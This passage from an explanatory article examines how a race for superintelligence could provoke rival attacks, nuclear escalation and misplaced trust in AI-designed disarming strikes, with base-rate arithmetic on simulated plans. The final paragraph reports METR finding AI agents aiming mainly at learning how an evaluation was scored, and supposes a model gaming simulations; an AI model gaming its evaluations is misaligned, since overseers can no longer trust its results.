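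A threatened state would probably start with something smaller than a nuclear strike. Delaney lists cyberattacks on AI training, sabotage of data centers, assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, and expects China to prefer the mildest. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence and, if China did expect that, about a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore about 42 percent. These are one researcher's personal estimates, but even a much lower probability would be a serious risk of seeking such a lead.

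Rivals could also respond by putting their nuclear forces on higher alert or pre-delegating launch authority, despite the greater risk of accidental war. Pimpale expects some of this to begin before anyone finishes the hardware, as soon as governments believe it might work.

A leader might also trust a system that doesn't work. Suppose that only 1 in 20 promising plans for a disarming strike would work against the enemy. All of those plans pass when tested in simulations, but so do 1 in 10 of the plans that would fail. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 that would work and 95 that would fail would pass, so a plan that passed would have only about a one-in-three chance of working. More realistic simulations would improve those odds, but their designers would still have to guess how the enemy would behave during a real strike.

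This mistake might be easier to make if the same AI models designed and tested the attack. METR found that the actions of the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. A model with that tendency could produce a plan that did extremely well in every simulation but was not much use against real submarines. Separate teams with different models could catch some of these errors, but they would have the same incomplete intelligence about the enemy and might all miss the same submarine.
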